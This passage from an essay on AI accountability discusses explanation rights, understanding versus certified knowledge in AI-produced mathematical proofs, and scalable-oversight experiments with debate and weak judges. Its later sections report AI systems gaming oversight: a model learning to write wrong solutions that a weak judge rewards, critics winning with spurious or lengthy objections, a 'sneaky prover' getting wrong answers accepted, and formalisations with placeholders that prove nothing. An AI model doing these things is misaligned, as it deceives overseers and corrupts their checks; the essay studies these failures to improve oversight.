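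This is a serious objection, but the proxies depend less on equal ability than on tests that do not rely on the expert's own judgment. Surgeons of equal ability agreed with one another about radical mastectomy for decades, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. A critic can also be far less able than the expert if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone who multiplied Cole's two factors, for example, would have caught an error in them.

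Weaker critics may even be useful because they make different mistakes from stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90 to 91.5 percent, although the three best models on their own reached 93.3 percent.

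Human reviewers might also make different mistakes from AI systems, but these experiments don't show how different. When a weak reviewer disagrees with a strong system, the system will also usually be right. The disagreement is therefore most useful as a sign of where to look, and the forum needs a further test to find out who is right. The pessimist is correct that proxies fail when no such test exists, even if many copies of a system agree.

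### Who may demand an answer

Having the right to ask for an answer is different from being able to judge it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines someone standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad, which gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off because he has no right to be there, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. You have that authority even if you know nothing about anatomy. Darwall thinks that both of you must be able to understand demands and act on them, but nearly every adult can do this.

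Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, gives a fuller account of who has this authority. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he holds that people are responsible for particular things, to particular people, in particular roles. A teacher, for example, must answer to her students and her school for how she marks essays, but not to a stranger on a bus. On this account, the right to ask depends on the relationship and can be lost. If the police lured someone into committing a crime, a court may have no standing to try him because of what the state did, however well the judge understands the evidence.

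Coeckelbergh bases the right to an explanation on being affected by a decision, and he adds that others may ask on behalf of someone who cannot. In his view, the explanation need not cover everything that contributed to the decision, and he suggests asking the people affected what they want to know. The machine's role is to help a human give the explanation.

But being affected doesn't fully explain who may ask for reasons. A new bakery may ruin the one across the street without owing its owner an explanation, and taxpayers may ask about a public contract that doesn't noticeably affect any of them. Duff's relationships explain these cases better. The cleaner who was refused an emergency payment has two such relationships with the city. As an applicant, she can ask why it turned her down, and as a citizen, she can ask why it counts loans from relatives against anyone.

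### An answer she cannot evaluate

Suppose a trustee invests money that an uncle left in trust for his nephew. When the nephew grows up, he can demand accounts even if he can't read a balance sheet. The trustee would be wrong to refuse on the grounds that the nephew wouldn't understand them. So a person can have a right to an answer that they cannot evaluate.

The trustee doesn't meet this obligation if he sends accounts in a private code that nobody else can read. If he sends ordinary accounts, the young man can take them to an accountant, who can tell him whether anything is missing. The accountant must be competent and must not work for the trustee. The young man also has to learn enough from her to decide what to do, such as whether to sue.

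The cleaner is in a similar position. She could take an explanation of her score to a welfare adviser, who could test whether the loans counted. She can judge some of the explanation without help, and the part most important to her may be only one sentence long. Whether families should lose public money for supporting one another is a question about values, and the engineers who built the model have no special expertise in it.

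An answer that nobody can evaluate might still have some value, because by giving it the city acknowledges that the woman it turned down had a right to ask. Darwall thinks such acknowledgment is part of what people owe one another. But answerability also requires that others can judge the reasons, which they can't do here. She keeps her right to an answer that can be judged, even if the city can't give one. If the city knows in advance that it won't be able to, it has a reason to make the decision some other way. If it finds out afterwards, it can review her case without the model or compensate her, although she still wouldn't learn why it turned her down.

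If no human could follow the explanation, an AI system could also advise her. Its advice would be of little use if the system were a copy of the city's model, or if both models had learned from the same data to overlook the same things. She would need some evidence that it catches errors the city's model makes, such as its results on past cases in which the city later admitted a mistake.

### How little is enough

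Requiring every forum to understand the grounds for itself is too strict, because it would disqualify juries, most courts and the young man whose money was in trust. But producing a document, holding a hearing or signing a form is not enough, since each can be done in exactly the same way whether the reasons are good or bad.

The weakest requirement that survives these cases has two parts. Somebody must be able to make an assessment that is more likely to favour the actor if the actor's reasons are good than if they are bad. The forum must also have reasons to believe that the assessment meets this condition, and those reasons must not come only from the actor or from anything likely to share its mistakes. The assessment can examine the grounds, the process or the actor's conduct under questioning. In Goldman's terms, the result must have a likelihood ratio above 1, and the forum should want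 a higher ratio the more harm a mistake could do.

A patient's second opinion usually meets this requirement, and so does a machine-checked proof of a statement that mathematicians have examined. An official who signs every letter and a model that approves whatever its copy has written don't meet it.

The assessment must also concern the reasons in question. An audit showing that the city's model predicts evictions accurately would meet the requirement for the model's predictions, but not for the city's decision to count loans from relatives.

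## Knowing that a conclusion is true and understanding why it is

A patient with a good second opinion may know that an operation will probably help her without knowing why. Anyone who believes the Riemann Hypothesis because proof checkers accepted Alpöge's code is in the same position. Defenders of track records and verification think such knowledge can often support accountability. Pessimists think it lacks what a forum most needs, an understanding of why the conclusion is true, and many mathematicians now have a similar complaint about AI proofs.

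### What understanding adds

Johannes Kepler published his three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619. He worked them out from Tycho Brahe's observations and had no explanation for them. Newton explained them in 1687 by deriving all three from gravity. The mathematician Terence Tao tells this story in Patel's interview, *Terence Tao*. Kepler trusted his laws because they fitted the best measurements in existence, but he could not say when they would fail. Newton's theory predicts that Jupiter and Saturn stray slightly from their ellipses, because planets also pull on one another.

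Linda Zagzebski's "Recovering Understanding" (2001) holds that we can know a single fact in isolation, but that understanding concerns how the parts of a subject fit together. Jonathan Kvanvig makes a similar point in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003). He gives the example of a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, and can answer any question about it correctly. Most books on the subject are wrong, and she picked an accurate one by luck, so Kvanvig thinks she understands the history without knowing it. Stephen Grimm replies in "Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?" (2006) that luck rules out understanding just as it rules out knowledge. A forum has a practical reason to side with Grimm, because a source that was right by luck will probably be wrong next time. Kvanvig and Grimm would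 both deny that the reader understood the history if she had only memorised separate answers.

Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p* is true. Someone who understands why *p* can usually:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that *p* when she learns that *q*;
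4. pick out *q* as the reason when she learns that *p*;
5. do the same for similar cases, where the facts and the reasons are a little different.

A rule from school arithmetic shows why the last ability matters. A number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of 4,572 add up to 18, so it passes. A pupil who has learned the rule from her teacher can apply it to any number, and a Lean proof would make her certain of it. Another pupil sees that 1,000 is 999 + 1, that 100 is 99 + 1 and that 10 is 9 + 1, so

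4,572 = (4 × 999 + 5 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 5 + 7 + 2)

The first bracket is always a multiple of 9, so only the digits matter. If someone asks whether the trick works for 3, she can say that it does, because 9, 99 and 999 are also multiples of 3. She can see that it fails for 7. The first pupil knows the rule for 9 just as surely, but would have to ask the teacher about 3 and 7.

In *On Epistemology* (2009), Zagzebski says that people can pass on knowledge by testimony but not understanding, though a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. If the teacher simply told the pupil the reason, she might memorise "because 10 is 9 + 1" and still have no idea what to say about 7. She would then know what the reason is without understanding it. Her explanation alone might fool an examiner, but asking her about 7 would reveal that she didn't understand.

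### Eleanor and her friend

Hills is mainly interested in morality. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills is willing to grant that Eleanor now knows this. But suppose a colleague asks whether it would also be wrong to eat oysters, or a hen that had died of old age. Eleanor can't say, because she doesn't know whether her friend objects to the pain, the killing or the effect on the climate.

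Hills thinks this matters for three reasons. Someone who understands why an action is wrong will more reliably do the right thing in new cases, can justify herself to other people, and can act for the right reasons. By contrast, if Eleanor refuses a steak only because of what her friend told her, animal suffering plays no direct part in her choice. Hills concludes that people should treat moral testimony as advice to think over, rather than just believing it.

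Accepting a theorem on authority is less of a problem than accepting a moral conclusion that way. If the Riemann Hypothesis were proved, a number theorist who used it without understanding the proof would wrong nobody, and nobody would think less of her character. A theorem is also exact about what it applies to, while the limits of a moral conclusion such as "eating meat is wrong" are vague until someone gives the reasons. And people act on moral conclusions toward others who may object. Suppose the council asks a highly reliable AI system whether it is fair to count relatives' loans against the cleaner, and the system says yes. When she replies that this penalises families for helping each other, a councillor can say how often the system has been right, but that doesn't address her objection, even if the system's answer was correct. It would also be very hard to show that the system was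 reliable, since moral claims have no equivalent of a proof checker and people disagree about which past answers were right.

Paulina Sliwa's "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) argues that a good person will sometimes rely on somebody else's moral judgment, for instance when she suspects that self-interest is distorting her own. This seems right for a private person who has to decide soon, but it is less helpful to a council, which can take its time and owes reasons to the people it governs.

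### What a person who only knows can answer

Hills's list concerns the reasons behind a conclusion, but a person can also reason forward from a conclusion without knowing why it is true. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which one of OpenAI's models proved in October 2026, is a good example. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the strip containing the zeta function's important zeros to a road seen from above, with the zeros as cars. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, every car is on the centre line. Before October, mathematicians could only show that a sliver along each edge was empty, and the sliver narrowed farther down the road. The new proof shows that if the road is divided into eight equal lanes, the two outermost lanes are empty.

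The zeros have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is at most about *x*^*θ*, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. With *θ* = 7/8, the error is at most about 10^87.5, so the estimate gets up to ten leading digits right. With *θ* = 1/2, as in the full hypothesis, the error is at most about 10^50, so up to 47 digits are right. Anyone who knows the theorems are true can work this out without having seen either proof.

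She can also explain why she relies on them by saying which checks people ran and who examined the formal statement. But she can't answer some questions about the grounds, such as why the proof clears one lane on each side instead of two, or whether the method would work for a related function.

A theorem at least specifies the conditions under which it holds. Conclusions outside mathematics rarely do. A hospital may know that a program detects tumours well, but the program's past results don't show which scanners or patients it would fail on. A lack of understanding therefore does more damage outside mathematics, even though the complaints about it come from mathematicians.

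Tao has proposed a test for AI proofs that is very close to answerability. He told a Stanford meeting that the right measure is whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions", more than whether anyone has generated or verified the proof (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the same author used to have the idea, write the text, take responsibility for mistakes and answer further questions. Holmes thinks a language model can't fill all these roles, and mathematicians disagree about how to divide them.

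Alpöge could answer some questions about his proof, but IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he admitted to limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, one of the subjects it depends on. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, while Tao noted that there was at least a human author to consult. Most of OpenAI's recent results have no obvious human author. The company lists itself as the author, and a spokesperson said one paper came from the work of everyone at OpenAI. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires a named person to take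 responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand.

### What proofs are for

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness. He thinks mathematicians, or machines, can't work as a service that supplies answers without explanations, because people who lack understanding don't know what to ask. When outsiders put a question to mathematicians, it usually isn't the one whose answer would help them most, and an answer that mathematicians produce in isolation usually isn't what outsiders need. Researchers made a similar mistake with the heart drugs that killed patients. They were right that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they needed to ask whether the drugs helped patients survive.

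Still, "inseparable" is too strong, because the error bounds above are useful to people who understand neither proof. Cohn's argument works better for a whole field over time, because someone who understands the subject has to decide which answers to look for.

Like Zagzebski, Cohn doubts that explanation alone can transfer understanding. Students have to rebuild the ideas for themselves, and so does a research community with a new proof. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for, because the wider community has not been able to follow it. Cohn concludes that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". In his experience, AI systems are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and their proofs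 tend to be messy, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculations. Human drafts are often like this too, but people try to clean them up.

Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Tao divided the work into five stages in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Someone produces a proof, then it is verified and explained. The community then digests the result by connecting it to what people already know, and eventually builds it into theory and teaching. AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot manage the other three alone. OKDiario's *Los matemáticos avisan* quotes the warning he gave at the same congress, months before the Riemann proof appeared, that mathematics was very close to an important result that people had proved and verified but nobody could explain.

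People searching for a proof also become experts, explore the surrounding mathematics and learn which approaches fail, as Tao explains in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. An AI system can reach an answer without producing any of this expertise or knowledge. By October, Tao was saying that blindly optimising problem-solving alone now harms the long-term health of mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

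In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Cohn or Tao. They start from the idea that a proof gives a mathematician reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust each other in practice, but each of them could in principle check the proof alone. A proof has to be intelligible for this to be possible, and its ideas have to be ones that people can share. Nobody can check 17 million lines of code this way, so they think an unintelligible formal derivation doesn't do what proofs are for, however certain it makes the conclusion.

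This treats two purposes of a proof as one. The first is to establish that a theorem is true, and the Lean code is probably better for that than an ordinary paper. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that the usual explanation of why they still work is that someone could formalize them. A mathematician can also run a checker herself instead of taking someone's word for the result. The second purpose is to pass on ideas, and De Toffoli and Duede are right about that, because a mathematician who has run every checker has learned nothing from the proof that she could use on another problem.

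### Truth first

Many people nevertheless think that certified truth is a large gain. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that the quasi-Riemann proof would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł calls its implications "staggering", because most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. The full hypothesis does even more, because a great many other proofs depend on it being true, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* notes. Those results no longer depend on an open question, even though nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true.

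No one person has ever had to understand a result completely. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine. An explanation can also come after the result. Astronomers used Kepler's laws for decades before Newton explained them. Alpöge likewise says, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he expects people to simplify his proof drastically, "likely immediately".

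Kepler's case is encouraging only up to a point. His three laws were short enough for anyone to work with, so Newton knew exactly what his theory had to explain. The same holds for the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but not for the proof. Each of Buzzard's 20 authors can also answer questions about their own part, whereas no human could do so for parts of Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians' attitudes to computer proofs may also depend on the assumption that they will be able to follow them, which no longer holds. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a group of mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in 2024 who all said they didn't care whether a human or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof.

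Certifying that a result is true may also not lead people to understand it. Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if they end up understanding it better. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* raises the concern that new problems could become scarce, because good conjectures have tended to come from struggling with old ones. If credit continues to work as it does now, a certificate could leave people with less reason to work on a problem than they had while it was open. Cohn expects the norms about credit to change, perhaps quickly.

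### Half a page and 265 pages

The quasi-Riemann proof shows how well mathematicians can digest a proof. OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long, and Radziwiłł said the company's papers on the subject were horribly written and that any journal would reject them immediately. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, he said he had condensed the argument to half a page. A student couldn't check the proof from half a page, and presumably only specialists would find it clear. But a specialist who has it can explain the main idea to others and take their questions.

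The specialists were well prepared to understand this proof. Quanta Magazine reports that it relied in part on techniques pioneered by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among those who unpacked it. Dunn, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Something similar happened with an earlier result. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the centre line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a concise note on the proof for other experts.

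Progress on the Navier–Stokes problem was slower. In September, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Since then, readers have also had to contend with different arguments in the paper and the certified code.

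For the full Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians had no paper to rewrite, not even a bad one. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof combines many things people had toyed with, while the new proof looked completely different at first glance. The new proof's ingredients are at least partly familiar, though. Tao thinks it uses the full power of the modern Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking distant areas of mathematics, and another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Almost no one has mastered that much mathematics.

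Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide to the proof, partly with AI's help. The second version, released two days after Alpöge's announcement, was 265 pages long, and a central step still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. A reader therefore can't follow the whole argument from the guide, but can tell exactly which claims it leaves unproved. The Lean code must somehow establish everything the theorem needs, but somebody still has to find where it does so and check that it proves the guide's 13 hypotheses. By early December, Defector reported that at least some Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument.

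Some mathematicians use AI to help them understand AI-written papers. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and the overall picture instead of reading the papers directly, then tries to fill in the details himself. Tao similarly used a chatbot to discuss a counterexample that Alpöge and Claude had found to another old conjecture, and to check some of the calculations. But in August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on one of Claude's papers after two hours, saying there was something in it but that it was too complicated.

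Kerr's second step makes his method fairly safe. The model may describe an argument that isn't in the proof, or one that doesn't work. If it doesn't work, he should get stuck when he tries to complete it. If he succeeds, he has a proof he can defend, whether or not it is the one the machine found. Someone with less training would have to stop after the first step, with a clear summary and no way to test it. Tao warns in Live Science that such a reader can no longer rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics, because AI systems sound convincing whether or not they are right.

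### Badly explained or too complex

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes proofs that nobody has explained well from proofs too complex for anyone to understand in a lifetime. Better writing would make only the first kind understandable to one person. The half page is good evidence that the quasi-Riemann proof was just badly explained. Nobody can yet say with confidence that this is also true of the Riemann proof.

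The length of the code is a poor guide to how comprehensible a proof is. Reading Alpöge's original code would take sixteen years, which fits within one career, but a reader might check every step and still be unable to say what the main idea was. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) may offer a better measure. Letovsky, who studied how programmers understand code, suggests that a proof is more comprehensible if it is shorter relative to a shared library of concepts. A proof can refer to known concepts instead of spelling them out, and if the same pattern occurs a hundred times, the author can define and name it once. A very long proof may therefore have a much shorter equivalent that the AI system didn't find or had no reason to look for.

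By this measure the signs are good, since one team cut the Riemann code by more than 99 percent within days. But software can shorten code in ways that make it harder to read, and a library counts as shared only if the reader has learned it. A two-line proof that relies on 50 years of number theory is short only for the few people who know that work. Nobody has shown that every important theorem has a proof short enough for people to follow, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

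A proof too complex to understand in one lifetime might be understood in twenty, if the people who understood the different parts could explain them to one another. A forum could question each of them, but nobody could explain from personal understanding how all the parts fit together. Litt is fairly hopeful about such a future. OKDiario contrasts him with the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who fears an archive of nearly forgotten results that no one knows how to use. Litt compares a large collection of proofs and guides to Borges's Library of Babel, and expects it to raise new questions and require new answers before people could understand it.

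A forum that demands an account of a proof or a decision needs to know whether the reasoning is badly explained or too complex to understand. If it is badly explained, the forum can insist on a better explanation and fault those who could have given one. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal made this complaint about Alpöge, saying he should have prepared an intelligible exposition before announcing the result. If the reasoning is too complex, insisting is pointless, and the forum has to decide whether to accept reasons for relying on the conclusion without understanding it. The two cases look identical at first, since in both an expert may give up on the document after two hours. The owner of a system also has an interest in saying that its reasoning is too complex, because explaining it costs money. A forum should therefore not accept this excuse until capable people have seriously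 tried to explain the reasoning and failed.

### People who notice that it was the wrong question

Attempts like these need people trained to make them. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, warns that the United States may be losing such people just as AI systems start to produce important mathematics. Park calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity. A country can store proofs indefinitely, but it keeps the capacity only if people who have it spend years training others.

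Park's main example is an old problem about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about it, using methods from a distant part of number theory. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and translated it into terms others could use. In Park's view, the disproof became knowledge because these people were there to receive it.

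The attempts to formalise the disproof are more worrying. One team gave the task to an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a formalisation only by assuming the two deepest results without proof. A person who knows the subject can spot such placeholders and assumptions, but someone who only knows that the code compiled can't, and will believe that the machine has answered the original question. Park fears a society that still has plenty of certified answers but too few people who can tell when a formal statement doesn't match the question they meant to ask.

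The same goes for looking inside AI systems. Researchers once trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, and then worked out that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle. Park points out that they could see this because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of such rotations. Without it, they would have had numbers they couldn't explain.

Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half and that Chicago announced a 30 percent reduction. These losses are serious, but Park attributes much of them to budget cuts and institutional turmoil, along with the belief that machines make mathematicians unnecessary. The essay is also a plea for funding, and Park doesn't estimate how many experts a country needs to catch such mistakes.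 A few may be enough for one theorem, as when a single reader found that Meta's textbook translations were wrong, but not for thousands of results a year. A shortage would also be hard to detect, because unnoticed mistakes wouldn't appear in any statistics.

When people rely on AI systems for serious decisions, Park wants those systems to state their most important claims in a form that software can check. Park grants that a valid proof can still answer a badly specified question. Someone must therefore be able to read the specification and object to it. Park thinks mathematicians learn to do this in seminars, where a famous speaker has to define terms and justify each step just as a first-year student would. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and others want training to include stronger oral defences, in which students answer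 questions about their work in person. A student who took the main argument from an AI system could still pass, but would have to understand it well enough to say what would happen if one of the assumptions changed.

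## Do AI explanations make people better judges?

Mathematicians can test what they learn from a machine's proof by trying to complete the argument themselves, but most people who have to judge an AI system's conclusions can't do that. Supporters of AI explanation expect these people to judge better after a system explains its answer or another system criticises it, while pessimists expect them only to feel more certain. Experiments can partly settle this, because researchers who know the right answers can count how often people reach them.

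### Four grandmasters

The most encouraging result comes from chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

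The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of such lists. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play along with worse alternatives. Write *z*⁺ for the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ for its numbers after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction with

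*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move *t*

so that the concept was at least as present all along the good line as along the bad one. Many directions satisfy this condition, and they preferred those that involved few of the network's numbers.

To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

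Each grandmaster tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Nobody named or described the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king so much that White could safely give up the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but two of the four new ones.

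All four players improved, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. The later puzzles were new, so the players could not have succeeded by remembering solutions, and applying an idea to different cases is a large part of understanding it.

But the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If teaching had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

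The setting was also unusually favourable. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's discovery can spread among people only if they can easily see that it works better, learn it and pass it on. Chess players can do all of this. The paper contrasts this with AlphaFold, whose success has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

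### Judges who could not read the story

In debate experiments, judges have the easier task of choosing between two answers after AI systems have argued about them. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In most studies, researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. After a debate, human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a simple baseline, and weaker AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. When the researchers optimised the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the same experiments showed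 that judges who heard a single consultant with no opponent agreed more often when the consultant was more persuasive, and became less accurate as a result.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an earlier experiment with human debaters that had a similar result. Researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories in front of judges who had not read them. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

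These judges didn't have the story that would have answered the question, but the debaters could tell them what was in it. The advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the story themselves, so debate may have helped mainly because the debaters found the right passage. That wouldn't help someone who has the whole argument but can't follow it.

### Judges who could see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer without help, debate was clearly better only when the judge lacked the text, and results were mixed otherwise.

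*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why the results are mixed. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The same model then acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with each answer. A weaker judge, which saw the whole problem, decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

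In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing the critic, taking the criticism on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument gave no benefit beyond the critic's opening statement.

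Researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate as a way to train a model, as Irving and colleagues had proposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model learned to solve mathematics problems, and its main reward was the verdict of a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic to oppose it, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and stayed near its peak. When the model was trained on the true answers, its accuracy reached 77.3 percent.

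This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy improved but that critics increasingly won with spurious objections. A critic can therefore protect a weak judge from one persuasive system and then exploit the same weakness itself.

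### People who start out wrong

Weaker models are cheap substitutes for human judges, but people bring their own opinions to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Consultancy did the most harm to people with mainstream beliefs whose consultant disagreed with them, lowering their accuracy from 65.5 to 52.6 percent.

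Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people as judges and withheld no information from them. The judges answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, but went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

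The gain from debate, from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, is statistically significant, but the final score may be no better than chance. If everyone had forgotten their first opinion and tossed a coin between the two answers, about 50 percent would have been right, and the final score of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

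AI judges reacted less predictably to the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. When they gave it a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. In both cases, debate moved it further toward the assigned belief. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond, and many debate experiments have used AI judges.

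### Solutions written to be checked

In the prover–verifier experiment on school mathematics, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. They also gave the solutions to people who had little time to judge them. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but became less accurate on those of the sneaky prover, which the researchers had rewarded for getting wrong answers accepted.

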